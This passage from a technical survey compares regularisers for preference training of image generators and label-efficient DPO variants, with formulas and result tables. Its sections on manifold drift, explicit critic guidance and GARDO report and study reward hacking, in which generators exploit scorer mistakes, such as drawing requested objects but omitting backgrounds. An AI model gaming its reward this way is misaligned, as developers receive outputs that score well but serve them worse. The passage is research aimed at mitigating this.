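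## Regularisers built for image generators

The models in the previous section take in pictures or sound and write text. DPO is harder to apply to models that generate pictures, even without an added regulariser, because its loss is calculated from the probabilities of finished outputs, which the most common kind of image generator cannot compute.

### How Diffusion-DPO replaces probabilities with errors

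A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Training mixes a picture $y$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $y_t = a_t y + b_t \epsilon$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $y_t$, the prompt $x$ and the step number $t$. The picture is intact at step 0 and almost entirely noise at the last step, $T$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards, at each step drawing a slightly cleaner picture from a bell-shaped distribution centred on its estimate.

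The probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute, but the probability of the finished picture is hard to compute because it is a sum over the countless sequences of noisy intermediate pictures that can produce it. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* that this makes the log-ratio DPO needs intractable.

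The usual way round the problem is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2023. They compare whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures, since the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Next, they use Jensen's inequality to replace the loss with an upper bound that needs only one randomly drawn step at a time. Finally, they add noise to a given picture and treat the result as a point on the path by which the model would have reached it, so they don't have to reconstruct that path.

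With these changes, each log-ratio turns into a difference between two squared errors. Write $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x)\|^2$ for the policy's error in predicting the noise and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

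where $w$ marks the chosen picture and $l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over pairs, steps and noise. A picture earns a positive implicit reward when the policy restores it better than the reference model does.

Image generators have a counterpart to likelihood displacement. A policy can lower the loss while getting slightly worse at denoising the chosen image, as long as it gets much worse at denoising the rejected one.

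Kim and colleagues object to the last approximation, because pictures with added noise are not the ones that the model passes through when it generates. Their alternative takes its targets from two further copies of the model, one fine-tuned on chosen pictures and one on rejected pictures. (They also describe a version that needs no labelled pairs.)

### SEE-DPO and its entropy term

*Sem-DPO* cited one paper that could support its claim about modality, and that paper is about diffusion models. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, start from the observation that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model whose pictures are not very varied to begin with. They therefore add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

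$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\gamma\,H(\pi_\theta), \qquad H(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. Both added terms contain $\pi_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta(1+\gamma)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/(1+\gamma)}}$$

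This is the old penalty with a larger coefficient and a flatter reference distribution. If the reference model favours one output over another by 9 to 1, then with $\gamma = 3$ the exponent is a quarter and the odds shrink to about 1.7 to 1. Solving for the reward and subtracting, as in DPO, gives the margin

$$m = \beta(1+\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

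These lines don't involve images or noise. Shekhar and colleagues apply them to single denoising steps, but the algebra is the same for whole outputs of any kind. They introduce denoising errors only afterwards, by the same substitution as in Diffusion-DPO, except that the policy's errors count $1+\gamma$ times as much as the reference model's.

Rearranging the margin shows what the change does in practice:

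$$m = \beta(1+\gamma)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right] + \beta\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The first part is ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$. The second part does not change during training if the reference model is frozen. It gives pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly a lower starting loss, so they influence training less than pairs that it ranks wrongly.

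The entropy bonus may suit language models better than the generators it was tested on. In the diffusion model that Shekhar and colleagues describe, every step adds noise of a fixed size, so the entropy of a step is the same whatever the network has learnt. The bonus therefore cannot make any one step more varied, and the benefit must come from the changed loss. A language model can spread its probability over more words at each step, which the bonus rewards.

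With text, though, the fixed part of the margin would depend on length, because longer answers have lower probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model is 50 lower than the rejected answer's because the chosen answer is longer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 3$ the pair starts at a margin of −15. Dividing the log-probabilities by length might fix this, but the experiments cover only images.

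Shekhar and colleagues added the entropy term to Diffusion-DPO and two related methods, D3PO and SPO, all on Stable Diffusion v1.5. D3PO assumes that every step towards the better picture was a better step, while SPO uses a scorer that can judge half-finished pictures. Diffusion-DPO learnt from human choices in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of preferences between generated images, with 800,000 prompts. For D3PO and SPO, the model generated new pictures from 4,000 prompts during training, and versions of PickScore, an automatic scorer, ranked them. All three methods still train on pairs. The table gives results with and without the entropy term.

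| | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Similarity between pictures (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 20.31 → 20.59 | −0.21 → 0.00 | 5.05 → 4.85 | 0.419 → 0.318 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 → 21.01 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 4.71 → 4.72 | 0.241 → 0.206 |
| SPO | 20.92 → 21.30 | 0.19 → 0.59 | 4.70 → 4.68 | 0.167 → 0.158 |

The last column compares pictures made from the same prompt, so a lower value means more variety. The results mostly support the method, but the aesthetic score fell for D3PO and slightly for SPO. Shekhar and colleagues write that their versions do better on every measure of diversity, but on one of them, the root-mean-square difference between pictures, SPO fell from 0.445 to 0.438. Ten people who rated pictures from 300 prompts saw more variety with the term and hardly any change in how well the pictures matched the prompts.

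Shekhar and colleagues tuned both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for their own versions but left the baselines at their default settings. Since $\gamma$ also acts as a larger $\beta$, a baseline with a tuned $\beta$ would have been a useful comparison. For SPO, every value of $\gamma$ above 1 gave a high PickScore, and negative values, which sharpen the reference distribution, did badly. Without the term, D3PO's scores kept rising while its pictures became noisy and repetitive. Diffusion-DPO did not collapse in this way, which Shekhar and colleagues attribute to its much larger data set.

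SEE-DPO does not support the claim that regularisers are "tailored to specific modalities". Its formula needs only the policy and the reference model, so the answer to all four questions from the first section is no, and only its experiments are specific to images.

### Better examples of dependence on images

A better example is DSPO (2025), the method for sharpening photographs that *Sem-DPO* also mentions. It relies on instance-level semantic guidance, which is information about what each object in a photograph is. Using it therefore requires a way to pick out and identify those objects, which have no obvious counterpart in text or music.

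Other methods depend more on the generator than on the picture. Earlier work had described how the early denoising steps, when the picture is mostly noise, determine the layout, and the later ones fill in texture. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) divided the steps into ten intervals, measured the implicit reward on 500 pairs in each, and found that it was much smaller in the early steps. Diffusion-DPO samples all steps equally often and weights them equally, so preferences about layout have little effect on training.

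They make two corrections. Training draws early steps more often, and a factor $\lambda(t)$ multiplies the reward difference:

$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}}\right)$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, "norm" rescales the values across steps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The factor is largest where noise dominates. It never goes below 1 because it also multiplies $\beta$, and a very small value would hold the model less closely to the reference model at that step. Sampling early steps more often was not enough alone.

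Kang and colleagues also update the reference model during training. A frozen reference keeps the policy near its starting point, which they believe limits what it can discover. Copying the policy into the reference every 32 training iterations removed that limit, but the model soon lost the ability to make plausible pictures. They therefore estimate how far the reference has moved from the original model, using the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a few chosen pictures, and stop updating the reference once the estimate passes a threshold. Updating the reference is an idea from work on language models, and a language model could compute a similar bound from its own probabilities, so only the correction by step needs a denoising process.

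The next table shows how often each model's picture scored higher than one from the original Stable Diffusion v1.5, averaged over five automatic scorers. All the models were trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 900,000 pairs.

| Test prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-DPO with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.8% | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| PartiPrompts | 72.3% | 64.9% | 78.2% |
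| HPDv2 | 77.7% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The gain over Diffusion-DPO is large, but Diffusion-DPO is a weak baseline, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning beat it on all three sets. The gain over supervised fine-tuning ranges from 0.3 to 5.9 points. The changes also helped stronger methods less. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO rose from 74.2% to 75.3%, and a text-to-image method also called DSPO rose from 76.9% to 77.5%.

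### Reward hacking as drift off the manifold

A small colour picture is made up of roughly 800,000 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. The combinations that look like real pictures form a thin region called the data *manifold*. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training can make a generator produce images outside this region. They define *manifold drift* as a trained model producing outputs that the original model could not produce.

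*Flow matching* is a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to a picture along a path. FlowDPO has the same form as Diffusion-DPO, with errors in the predicted velocity in place of errors in the predicted noise. DPO changes how often a language model produces each text, but every output is still a sequence of words from the same vocabulary, whereas in a flow model it changes the pictures themselves. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective gives no probability to pictures that the reference model could never produce, but training adjusts the velocities directly, and nothing prevents it from leading to such pictures. The rejected half of the loss is probably the cause when this happens, because it pushes the model away from a picture without specifying what to produce instead.

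The theorem behind this account shows only that if one training step moves an output even partly at right angles to the manifold, the output leaves the manifold. This is nearly true by definition and would hold for any loss. Han and colleagues say they have not shown that every FlowDPO update drifts.

Their toy experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small flow model on points from a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and an unwanted dip, and then fine-tuned it on preference pairs for 10,000 steps. At $\beta = 1$, FlowDPO put 92% of its points in the preferred region, but none of them lay on the surface. At $\beta = 100$, 88% stayed on the surface, but only 43% reached the preferred region. With a KL penalty added at $\beta = 1$, 87% were on the surface and 52% were in the preferred region.

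ThermoDPO, their remedy, adds a third term inside the logarithm of the loss. With $e$ now standing for the velocity error and $\Delta = e_\theta - e_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the version that they test is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau\log\left(1 + \exp\frac{\Delta^w - \Delta^l}{\tau} + \exp\frac{(1-t)^2\,e_\theta^w}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for the finished picture to 1 for pure noise. The temperature $\tau$ is usually $t/\beta$. Without the last term, the formula is a rescaled FlowDPO loss. The last term grows with the policy's error on the chosen picture, so a policy cannot reach a low loss by getting worse at both the chosen and rejected pictures.

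Suppose the reference model's error is 1 on both pictures. One policy has errors of 0.5 on the chosen picture and 1.5 on the rejected one, and another has errors of 3 and 4. The difference $\Delta^w - \Delta^l$ is −1 for both policies, so FlowDPO gives them the same loss. At $t = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, ThermoDPO gives the first a loss of 0.44 and the second a loss of 0.86. The anchor in mDPO also distinguishes between such policies, but it uses probabilities instead of errors.

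Han and colleagues prove that their original loss, which weights the terms differently, is at least the squared distance between the manifold and the policy's reconstruction of the chosen picture. The bound covers reconstructions of training pictures, not newly generated ones. All the experiments use the version above, and the same argument proves the bound for that version only when $t$ is at most 0.5.

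In the toy experiment, ThermoDPO put 93% of points in the preferred region and kept 92% on the surface. The test on real images used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and preference pairs favouring correctly rendered text. In the table, OCR measures the accuracy of that text. The other columns, GenEval (objects, counts and positions) and HPSv3 (predicted human preference), were not training targets.

| | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 |
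|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

ThermoDPO has the best average gain over four measures, 16.0%, against 13.8% for FlowDPO with a KL penalty. However, simply fine-tuning on the chosen pictures did better on everything except the text that training was meant to improve. The ranking also depends on guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. The table uses a guidance of 4.5. At 2.0, ThermoDPO's average gain was 4.7%, behind FlowDPO combined with fine-tuning (9.3%) and fine-tuning alone (6.9%). People who compared pictures from 30 prompts generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality, but that is a small sample.

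ThermoDPO needs a flow model, so the answer to question (b) is yes. It needs no encoder or additional labels. A language model could use the negative log-probability of the chosen answer in place of $e_\theta^w$, but the geometric justification would not apply, because a language model can only output tokens from its vocabulary.

### What a plain KL penalty achieves

Much of the evidence on KL penalties for image generators comes from training on reward scores rather than preference pairs. As in the second stage of RLHF, the policy learns to generate outputs that score higher. It can therefore exploit the scorer's mistakes as they appear, which a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs cannot do, so findings from one setting may not hold in the other.

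Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on reward scores and repeatedly saw them take shortcuts, such as drawing the requested objects but leaving out the background. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults. Liang and colleagues conclude that KL mainly changes how long reward hacking takes to appear. They did not measure this in their main experiments, so it remains an observation, though a plausible one, because a penalty on distance does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Training on several rewards at once also delayed the shortcuts without preventing them, and they still recommend stopping early.

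The results on pairs from Han and colleagues are mixed on this point. At a guidance of 2.0, FlowDPO scored almost the same on OCR with the KL penalty (0.92) as without it (0.93). The penalty raised GenEval from 0.49 to 0.56 but lowered HPSv3 from 7.18 to 6.58. At a guidance of 4.5, the version with KL was better on every measure, as the table above shows.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty slows training on reward scores, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that is usually worse than the policy could become. They argue that the penalty also discourages abilities the reference lacks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without the penalty and 9% after training with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

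Their replacement, GARDO, changes three things:

- *Which pictures incur the penalty.* Only about 10% of each batch does, namely the pictures that the training reward ranks far higher than two other scorers do. A large disagreement suggests that the reward is mistaken.
- *What the penalty measures distance from.* The reference model resets to the current policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps.
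- *How much credit a good picture earns.* A picture with an above-average score counts for more if it differs from the others made for the same prompt, as measured by the image encoder DINOv3.

Kang and colleagues stop updating the reference once it has moved too far from the original model. GARDO's reset instead updates the reference when the policy has moved too far from it, so GARDO sets no limit on the total distance from the original. Its other two changes may be what makes this safe.

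The table compares runs of equal length, with one model trained on rendering text and another on GenEval. "Target" is the score on the trained task.

| | Text: target | Text: HPSv3 | GenEval: target | GenEval: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

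The KL penalty gave the best quality and the lowest target scores. This fits Liang and colleagues' account, since those runs may not have got far enough to show the damage. GARDO is more informative because it reached almost the same target scores as the runs without KL, and its pictures scored much higher on HPSv3. A high reward therefore need not cause the damage. Without the bonus for variety, GARDO's HPSv3 score on the GenEval task was 8.61, so the selective penalty and the resets account for most of the improvement over 6.91.

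GARDO needs outside models for this, two scorers and an encoder, so the answer to question (c) is yes. The two scorers are small. He and colleagues call the scorers' overhead negligible for images, but leave open whether the approach would scale to video, where generating and scoring each sample takes far more computation.

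## Regularisers that need more labels, and ways to need fewer

GARDO uses outside scorers to regularise an image generator. Other methods require additional data, such as examples of the model's old behaviour, correct outputs, numerical scores or corrected answers. Some of this data must come from paid annotators, but the developer already had some of it when making the preference pairs.

### Clean images that preserve old behaviour

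CLIP, the encoder that matches pictures with text, has an odd weakness. If someone writes "cat" across a photograph of a dog, CLIP may classify the photograph as a cat. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, used preference training to correct this. CLIP doesn't generate anything, so they treat its choice from a fixed list of captions as the output:

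$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(I_\theta(x)\cdot T(y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(I_\theta(x)\cdot T(y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $I_\theta(x)$ is the vector for the image, $T(y)$ is the vector for a caption, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the best match dominates. The chosen caption names the object in the picture, and the rejected one names the word written on it.

Training only on doctored pictures could spoil CLIP's handling of ordinary ones. Afzali and colleagues therefore add a KL term on a separate set of clean images, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{clean}}$:

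$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{clean}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

As the first section described, preference data cover too few *outputs* for DPO's own regulariser to work as intended. This term deals with missing *inputs*, since doctored pictures give little information about how the model treats clean ones. It needs no labels, because the frozen model supplies the behaviour to preserve. The pairs also took little work to make, because the pictures came from ImageNet-100, which is already sorted into 100 classes, and software added the misleading words.

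CLIP averaged 31.3% accuracy on doctored pictures from eight data sets. The best rival defence reached 46.3%, and the best version of the new method reached 51.7%. That version used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked as desirable or undesirable, and was 0.8 points behind the best rival on the original pictures. These comparisons don't include the same loss without the clean images, so they don't show how much the added term contributes. The term may contribute little, because its weight in the KTO version was only 0.01.

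A second experiment did use labels in the regularisation set. Afzali and colleagues reversed CLIP's choice between captions such as "The man is working" and "The woman is working", while trying to preserve its recognition of the activity. To preserve that recognition, they paired the images with captions about a "person" doing the activity, which requires knowing which activity each image shows. A regularisation set thus needs labels if it must preserve one ability while training removes a closely related one.

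### Real scans as targets

Some regularisers require a correct output for each input. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalDPO*, trained models to estimate a PET scan, which shows metabolic activity, from a CT scan, which mainly shows anatomy. The models are relatives of the diffusion models in the previous section, but their denoising path leads from the CT scan to the PET scan instead of from pure noise to a picture. Preference training uses denoising errors in the same way as Diffusion-DPO. The full loss is

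$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the loss that trained the model in the first place, and $\lambda$ is 11. Zhang and colleagues describe this term as preserving the pretrained model, which might suggest that it needs only a frozen copy. In fact it measures the error on the real PET scan that belongs to each CT scan, so the answer to question (d) is yes.

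In this project the requirement called for no extra data, because the preference pairs already depended on the same real scans. For each CT scan, the model generated 20 candidate PET scans. Software compared them with the real one on the location of bright regions, overall structure and two measures of intensity error. It kept a pair only if the chosen candidate scored better than the rejected one on all four. For one of the two models, this produced 48,545 training pairs from 12,704 CT scans without anyone judging an image. A developer who had radiologists' preferences but no real PET scans could not compute the term.

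The table shows the average intensity error on 246 test images for the two models, BBDM and CPDM. Lower is better.

| Training | BBDM | CPDM |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 711 | 751 |
| DPO alone | 2,143 | 1,498 |
| More training on real scans, no preferences | 701 | 755 |
| DPO with a guard on the chosen candidate | 704 | 1,264 |
| DPO with real scans and a drift penalty | 623 | 1,149 |
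| MedicalDPO | 617 | 727 |

DPO alone tripled BBDM's error and doubled CPDM's. The guard is a label-free alternative that applies a penalty only when the policy denoises the chosen candidate worse than the reference model does. It returned BBDM's error to roughly its starting level but failed on CPDM. Raising $\beta$ also needs no labels. With DPO alone on CPDM, raising it from 50 to 800 cut the error from 1,424 to 788, which is still worse than no preference training.

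The rise in CPDM's error from 727 to 1,149 is hard to explain. As Zhang and colleagues write them, the last two losses in the table differ only in a small penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty should not have such a large effect, so something else may have differed between the runs. The case for real scans is therefore stronger on BBDM, but even there the evaluation covers image quality and not whether a doctor could use the result.

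### Scores and corrections

Some data sets contain a numerical score for each output as well as the preference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the scores to set how large each pair's margin should be:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, $f$ is an increasing function such as the logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With an offset of 2, a pair whose margin has reached 2 still has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.12 in plain DPO, so training keeps widening the margin. With the logarithm, a score difference below 1 gives a negative offset, so nearly tied pairs lose influence sooner.

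Amini and colleagues report that this works better than DPO, especially when pairs are scarce. The scores can come from people or from a reward model, but every output needs one. The offset also does not address likelihood displacement, because policies A and B from the first section have the same margin and therefore still have the same loss.

Corrections reveal *where* an answer went wrong. For RLHF-V (2023), Yu and colleagues asked people to correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images. The original description became the rejected answer and the corrected one became the chosen answer. In the DPO loss, they replaced the log-probability of each answer with a weighted average over its tokens (words or parts of words):

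$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_i) + \gamma\sum_{i\in\text{corrected}}\log p(y_i)\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}$$

If 5 of an answer's 100 tokens differ and $\gamma$ is 5, those tokens get about 21% of the weight instead of 5%. With about 1,400 corrected samples, Yu and colleagues reduced the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%.

Writing a correction takes longer than picking the better of two answers, but a program can then find the changed passages by comparing the original and corrected answers, so the weighting needs no further labels. It does need pairs that differ by small edits, because two answers written independently would differ almost everywhere and leave the weighting little to emphasise.

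HA-DPO (2023) replaced the human corrector with GPT-4, which checked descriptions of images against the existing annotations in Visual Genome, a collection of labelled pictures. GPT-4 then rewrote the correct and incorrect descriptions in a similar style. The similar style addresses the shortcut described in the section on altered inputs, where a model tells the chosen answer from the rejected one by its wording. HA-DPO raised the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, a model that reads images and text, from about 51%, little better than guessing, to about 86% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. The method still relies on people having annotated the Visual Genome pictures, but HA-DPO did not have to repeat that work.

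### AEPO and the claim about annotation

The second paper that *Sem-DPO* cites for its claim about modality and annotation is *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024). Jinnai and Honda's method, AEPO, selects which answers to label.

A language model first writes up to 128 answers to each prompt. AEPO then selects two of them for an annotator to compare. Write $u(y,y')$ for the similarity of two answers, measured with a text encoder, and $\bar u(y)$ for an answer's average similarity to the others. When it selects two answers, AEPO picks the pair with the highest value of

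$$\bar u(y_1) + \bar u(y_2) - \lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

The first two terms favour answers that resemble many of the others, which earlier work had found to be a good sign of quality. The last term favours two answers that differ. The annotator then compares the two, and training continues with ordinary DPO.

AEPO is meant to reduce the number of labels. It adds no term, weight or constraint to the training loss, so it is not a regulariser. Jinnai and Honda describe annotation as the main bottleneck in building preference data, which may be why *Sem-DPO* cites them, but they mean the cost of the pairs themselves. SEE-DPO did not support the part of the claim about modality, so neither citation supports the claim. The offset loss and MedicalDPO would have been better evidence for the part about annotation.

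The table shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the trained model's answer to the model's answer before preference training. The first three rows use the same total number of labels. In the last two rows, the annotator rates every answer, and the best and worst become the pair.

| Which answers the annotator saw | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random per prompt | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
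| Two selected by AEPO | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| Eight per prompt, for a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| 128 per prompt, for all prompts | 67.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |

On harmlessness, AEPO came close to the last row with one sixty-fourth of the labels. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it closed about a third of the gap, and on helpfulness it was hardly better than random selection. With no weight on variety ($\lambda = 0$), the AlpacaFarm figure fell to 55.3%, below random selection, probably because the model learns little from a comparison of two similar answers. The annotator in all these tests was a reward model, and people might find it harder to compare two answers that are both typical of what the model writes.

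### Correcting machine-made labels

Another way to save labels is to have people compare some of the pairs and a machine label the rest. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to correct for the machine's mistakes.

Let $z$ be 1 if people prefer the first of two pictures and 0 if they prefer the second. Let $\hat g$ be the machine's guess at $z$, and let $m$ be the first picture's implicit reward minus the second's. DPO is then a classifier with the loss $\ell(m,z) = -z\log\sigma(m) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-m)$. With $n$ pairs in total, of which people labelled $n_l$, the corrected loss is

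$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}}\ell(m,\hat g) + \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(m,z)-\ell(m,\hat g)\big]$$

The first sum uses the machine's label for every pair. The second adds the change in loss when human labels replace the machine's. If people labelled a random sample of the pairs, the result equals, on average, the loss from full human labelling, however inaccurate the machine's labels are.

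The correction weakens one of DPO's safeguards, though. Pham and colleagues show that the formula amounts to training each human-labelled pair towards the target

$$\hat w = \hat g + \frac{n}{n_l}(z-\hat g)$$

The slope of a pair's loss with respect to its margin is $\sigma(m)-\hat w$. If people label a quarter of the pairs, and the machine guesses 0 for a labelled pair where the human answer is 1, the target $\hat w$ is 4 and the slope stays between −4 and −3 however large the margin becomes. In plain DPO, the pull on a pair starts at 0.5 and fades to zero as the margin grows. Unlabelled pairs with the same kind of mistake pull the other way, so the pulls balance if the model treats similar pairs alike. A model that memorised individual pairs could widen the margins of the corrected ones without limit. The experiments trained one model for only 1,000 steps and the other for 100, so they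 provide little evidence about this risk.

Pham and colleagues trained two image generators on 5,000 pairs. The table gives PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference.

| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
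| DeDPO with labels from CLIP | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| DeDPO with labels from the policy itself | 21.84 | 22.62 |

With labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, DeDPO matched full human labelling at a quarter of the human effort. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of a test sample. CLIP agreed on about 50%, no better than random guessing, so its labels should add nothing to the 1,250 human ones. They added nothing on SDXL, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 they appeared to help almost as much as Qwen's. That gain probably has some other cause, such as chance or the changed form of the loss.

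On a second data set, HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels, so the machine labels had no lost performance to recover. The uncorrected mixture scored slightly higher than DeDPO, at 21.69 against 21.66.

In the last row of the PickScore table, the policy labels the pairs with its own implicit reward instead of relying on an outside model. On SDXL, this removed most of the benefit. A possible reason is that Pham and colleagues' theory assumes the labeller learned from different data than the policy. When both have trained on the same human labels, the labeller makes few mistakes on those pairs, so the correction has little to measure.

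### Photographs in place of preference labels

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, use no preference labels. They argue that a preference between two generated pictures is a weak signal when both have faults, because even the chosen one may show the model something it should avoid. They instead use professional photographs as the chosen pictures and damaged copies of those photographs as the rejected ones.

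Chen and colleagues make each copy with two models. U²-Net finds the most noticeable part of the photograph, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraws that part from the text prompt, usually less well than the original. They discard copies with no visible damage, a check that mDPO did not apply to its altered images. The photograph and its copy are otherwise almost the same, so the comparison is mainly about the faults.

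Photographs can be very different from anything the generator would produce, which makes preference training less stable. Chen and colleagues therefore first train the model to rank photographs above the pictures it currently generates. The loss stops widening the gap once a photograph ranks far enough above the generated picture. This cap is a regulariser that needs no labels, and it would also work for text or sound. They then run Diffusion-DPO on the damaged copies.

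Chen and colleagues report results comparable to those of existing preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, with only 512 pairs. The method saves labels, but the answers to questions (a) and (c) become yes, because it needs a way to damage pictures and two outside models to do it. Question (a) was about altering inputs, but altering outputs ties a method to its modality just as firmly. A speech developer would need a counterpart to inpainting that reliably makes a recording worse. The method also still relies on human judgement, because photography platforms and an aesthetic filter had already selected the photographs. The rejected pictures show only the faults that one inpainting model tends to make, and a generator may have others.

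IRIS (2026) makes a similar trade-off. It uses the model's own implicit reward as a training signal, but includes a conditional image term like mDPO's, which requires altered images.

### Labels from the policy itself

A method that needs neither an alteration nor an outside model has to get its labels from the policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, do this for text, starting from 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of a larger collection called UltraFeedback. Their method, SPA, first trains a model on these pairs with DPO. In each of three further rounds, the model writes two answers to every new prompt and labels them itself. The chosen answer is the one with the higher implicit reward

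$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{i-1}$ is the model from the previous round and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model from before any preference training. An answer wins if preference training has raised its probability more than the other's. The rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

The obvious danger is that the model will reinforce its own mistakes. SPA therefore finds the 10% of pairs whose labels look least certain and trains them towards a 90% preference instead of complete certainty. Conservative DPO, described in the first section, uses such a target for every pair. To judge certainty, SPA exaggerates the difference between the current model and the reference model:

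$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here $h$ denotes a model's raw scores for possible next tokens. The result approximates a model trained for longer or with a weaker KL penalty. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the answer to all four questions is no.

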